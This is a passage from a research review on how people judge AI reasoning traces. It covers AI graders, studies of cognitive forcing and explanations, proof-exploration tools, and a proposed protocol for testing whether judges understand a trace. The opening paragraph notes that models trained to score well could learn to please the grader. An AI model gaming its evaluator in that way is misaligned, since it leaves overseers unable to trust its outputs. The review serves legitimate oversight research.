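The proposed score also covers only tasks that the model solves. Traces that end in wrong answers may be easier or harder to read, and in those a judge most needs to notice a problem. Calibration can also go out of date. If a new model uses unfamiliar shorthand, an AI grader may follow it easily while people can't, and ratings of older traces won't correct for this. If developers trained models to score well, the models could learn to please the grader, just as they can learn to please human judges.

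Some developers go further and draw conclusions about people from AI judges' verdicts. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that learned to reason without human-written examples. The paper defines comprehensibility as how well a human reader can follow the steps, but it used an AI judge to assess this. On 90 competition problems, the judge compared the model's reasoning traces with those of four other models and chose the better trace in each pair. The model won most of its comparisons against each rival, and the paper concludes that human readers find its reasoning easier to understand and follow.

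The comparisons don't show that, because the judge had to weigh the number of reasoning flaws along with clarity and logical coherence. A trace could win because it had fewer mistakes. On problems that all five models solved, the winning traces averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half the length of the others. They also often had labelled steps. People may like these features too, but they don't always find errors best in the formats they like. AI judges can also react to form in their own way, as Chen and colleagues found when they varied the amount of detail in a trace.

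To support claims about comprehension, researchers would have to calibrate the grader against human performance. They could plant errors in a sample of traces, ask people to find and explain them, and train the grader to predict how often people succeed. They would need to include traces with wrong answers and collect new human results for each new model. If the grader's predictions were accurate on traces it hadn't seen, its scores would be evidence of how well people can check a model's reasoning, at least for readers and problems like those tested.

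## What gets judges to understand before they approve?

Two-sided explanations, debate, and training models for legibility all change what judges read. Researchers have also tried to change how people read, by making them think before seeing the AI's answer, withholding the answer, teaching them to question each step, and building tools for exploring a text. Some of these aids improved verdicts and others improved comprehension, but few of the experiments measured both.

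### Answering first, or waiting

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts snap judgements at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions for AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

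In one version, people answered first and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately chose the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time. That rose to 27% with a forcing function and 49% with no AI. The three versions of the forcing function worked about equally well.

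Over all the questions, however, people were about as accurate with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), because they also followed the AI less often when it was right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. They followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. On these rough figures, forcing made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more sceptical (c moved from about −0.5 to −0.2).

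Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) could be due to chance. The remaining evidence is a correlation. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, but trusting people may check less whatever the design.

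The experiment had no comprehension test, so it shows only that people's verdicts improved when they had the aid. Showing part of an explanation may have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions in two experiments, one on finding shortest paths and one on correcting text.

### Explanations without an answer

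Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what people had learned once the help was gone. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each of eight nutrition facts, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, came up in three questions about different meals. People answered one question before receiving help, one with help and one afterwards. For someone who improved, the learning score was

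learning = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

where "before" and "after" are shares of correct answers. A person who went from 50% to 75% made half of the possible improvement and scored 0.5. If someone got worse, the researchers divided the drop by the "before" score instead.

In each experiment, the comparison condition told people only whether they had answered correctly.

| Help from the AI | Learning with this help | Learning in the comparison condition |
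|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation clearly improved learning over the comparison condition. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. Someone told only that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still has to work out which meal that favours.

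Answering first improved verdicts in the earlier experiment, but people learned nothing measurable from it in this one. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may lead people to think harder about what they already know without combining that knowledge with the AI's explanation. If so, a judge who answers first may be better at resisting bad advice but still not understand the AI's reasoning.

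Participants took the final questions in the same session, which lasted a median of six minutes, so the long-term effect is unknown. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment can't show what people would learn from a faulty explanation.

### Explaining the likely mistake

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer but ignore the answer the reader had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used a model of ordinary people's choices to predict the reader's answer, then explained why the AI's answer was better.

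Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A conventional explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The new kind of explanation said that many people would choose resistance training for her, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The same approach could explain how to find the overall average for two classes, one of 20 pupils averaging 70 and one of 30 averaging 80. The explanation might say that many people would average 70 and 80 to get 75, but that the larger class counts for more.

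The 628 participants did five tasks alone, 14 with help and five more alone. After adjustment for their starting level, their scores on the last five were:

| Help during the middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the predicted human choice | 47% |
| Comparison with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% |
| Conventional explanation | 39% |
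| No AI | 32% |

The difference between 47% and 39% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The evidence that predicting the mistake is better than comparing with a random alternative is weaker (p = 0.09). The 15-point lead over people without AI may be overstated, because the researchers excluded very inaccurate participants only from the groups that had AI help. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

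How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt. Despite the learning, they were no better at rejecting bad advice, and followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the comparison was wrong too, so the explanation directed readers' attention to two bad options.

Unlike in the meal experiment, people who answered first followed wrong suggestions just as often (59%). Buçinca and colleagues think an explanation of why someone's own answer was worse may have been persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. They didn't test whether the learning lasted.

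### Teaching people to explain each step to themselves

Training can also change how people read an ordinary text. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) gave mathematics students a short booklet on explaining proofs to themselves. According to a Loughborough University guide, the training teaches students to question their understanding of each statement and to relate it to other statements and to what they already know. They also learn to distinguish explaining a line from paraphrasing it or just noting whether they followed it.

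In step 3 of the proof about primes, N is greater than 1, so some prime q divides it. A reader who thinks "so N has a prime factor" has paraphrased the line, and one who thinks "that makes sense" has only monitored their own reaction. A self-explanation would add the reason missing from the proof, such as "every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and if N is itself prime, then q is N".

In the first of three experiments, trained students scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test than untrained students. If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained student would do better than about 83% of untrained ones. In the second, training made students shift their attention around the proof more often, as mathematicians do. In the third, studying the booklet for 15 minutes during a lecture improved students' comprehension, and the effect persisted. Of these aids, this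 training has the best evidence that a gain in comprehension can outlast the session.

By contrast, adding explanations to a proof can reduce how much readers retain. Hodds and colleagues describe an earlier study of e-Proofs, which are computer presentations of proofs with highlighting, arrows and spoken commentary. Students who used an e-Proof retained less than students who read the plain proof for the same length of time, perhaps because the commentary gave them less reason to explain the proof to themselves.

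Comprehension scores don't show whether trained students would reject more invalid proofs. Hodds and colleagues suggest that students may miss logical errors because they don't read thoroughly enough, in which case the training should help. But readers can also convince themselves that a false step is right by explaining it. Someone reading the false rule about averages might reason that each class's average represents that class fairly, so the average of the two must represent everyone fairly.

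### Tools for exploring proofs and long traces

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that links a written proof to a version in Lean and runs the proof on numbers the reader chooses. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2, because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) and both factors are then greater than 1. If a reader moves a slider to x = 2, the product becomes 1 × 3, which is prime, and the tool marks the statements in the proof that no longer hold. Readers can also click on a variable to see which later steps depend on it.

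Sixteen computer science students spent 15 minutes studying one pair of proofs with the tool and 15 minutes studying another pair with Google's Gemini chatbot. They then answered comprehension questions from memory, averaging 2.59 out of 3 on the proofs they had studied with the tool and 1.67 on those they had studied with Gemini. They were no better at putting scrambled proof steps in order when they had used the tool. Thirteen of the 16 preferred the tool, which was consistent with the higher comprehension scores.

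Speed may explain much of the gain. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples with the tool but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. The comprehension questions also favoured the tool somewhat, since several concerned examples, assumptions and links between steps, which the tool displays directly. Students did not have to find an error in a proof or take a later test.

Few long reasoning traces come with a formal version that readers can run. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users what made errors in such traces hard to diagnose. The users found the traces long and repetitive, and they struggled to connect conclusions to premises when the model jumped ahead or went back to correct itself. They also had few ways to check a claim beyond searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

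The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic program to test whether steps follow from their premises. It marks suspect steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them. One participant used it on a question about the 1977 New York Yankees baseball team. He traced the answer to a statistic that the model had introduced with "but I'm not sure" and later repeated as fact, without new evidence.

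In a test on 13 traces, the tool caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct, so a reader would have to dismiss most of them. Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues collected these ratings and users' comments, but did not compare how many errors people found with the tool and with plain text.

### A protocol for one judge and one trace

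The experiments leave a developer with a choice between aids that have different benefits.

| Aid | Tested comprehension | Rejection of wrong AI answers | When the researchers tested comprehension | Main cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first or waiting | No gain from answering first; waiting not tested | Better in the meal experiment | Same session | An extra answer, or 30 seconds |
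| Explanation without an answer | Better | Not tested | Same session | Working out the answer |
| Explanation of the likely mistake | Better | No change | Same session | Considering a second option |
| Self-explanation training | Better | Not tested | Same session and later | 15 to 20 minutes, once |
| Explorable proof | Better on questions, not on ordering steps | Not tested | Same session | Learning to use the tool |
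| Flags on suspect steps | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Checking many false flags |

Developers could combine some of these ideas with the tests of error localisation and transfer from earlier experiments, for example in the protocol below. Researchers have tested its parts separately, but nobody has validated the combination.

Suppose a model writes a correct trace for the problem about the two classes, where 20 pupils average 70 marks, 30 average 80, and all 50 average 76.

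1. The judge has two minutes to solve the problem before seeing the trace.
2. The judge reads the trace and says whether all of its steps are correct. This verdict is final.
3. The judge names any step they doubt and explains the doubt in a sentence.
4. With the trace hidden, the judge solves a changed problem, in which a third class of 10 pupils with an average of 52 joins the others. The right answer is 4,320 ÷ 60 = 72.
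5. The judge says how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that the trace is correct.

Three invented judges might respond as follows:

| | Ana | Ben | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempt | 76 | 75 | 75 |
| Verdict | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Doubt | None | "Why not just average 70 and 80?" | None |
| Changed problem | 72 | 72 | 67.3 |
| Confidence | 95% | 85% | 90% |

A rating form would record three approvals, with Dev more confident than Ben. Ana's endorsement was informed, though she already knew the method and may have learned nothing from the trace. Ben started with the false rule, noticed that the trace contradicted it, and could then use the correct method. Dev also started with the false rule. He raised no doubt when he approved a trace that contradicted his answer, and he then averaged the three class averages, so his endorsement was probably deferential.

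One changed problem can't establish whether Dev understood the trace, because Dev may have understood it and made a slip. Suppose that half of all judges understand a trace, and that 90% of those who do can solve the changed problem, along with 20% of those who don't. A judge who solves the problem then has an 82% chance of having understood the trace, and one who fails has an 11% chance. Solving a second, independent problem with the same success rates would raise the 82% to 95%.

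Researchers should also give some judges a copy with a planted error. If Dev approved that copy too, he was almost certainly deferring to the model.

The full protocol might take seven minutes, compared with two for reading this short trace and giving a verdict. For 100 such traces, that is nearly 12 hours instead of three hours and 20 minutes. Using the protocol on a random tenth of the traces would add only 50 minutes. However, judges would know from the first step which traces were sampled and might read those more carefully. Leaving out the judge's own attempt would avoid this, but then nobody could distinguish Ana from Ben.

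Someone also has to write each changed problem and check that a wrong method doesn't give the right answer. For example, if the third class had 50 pupils with an average of 60, the correct overall average would be 68, but a judge could also get 68 by averaging 76 and 60.
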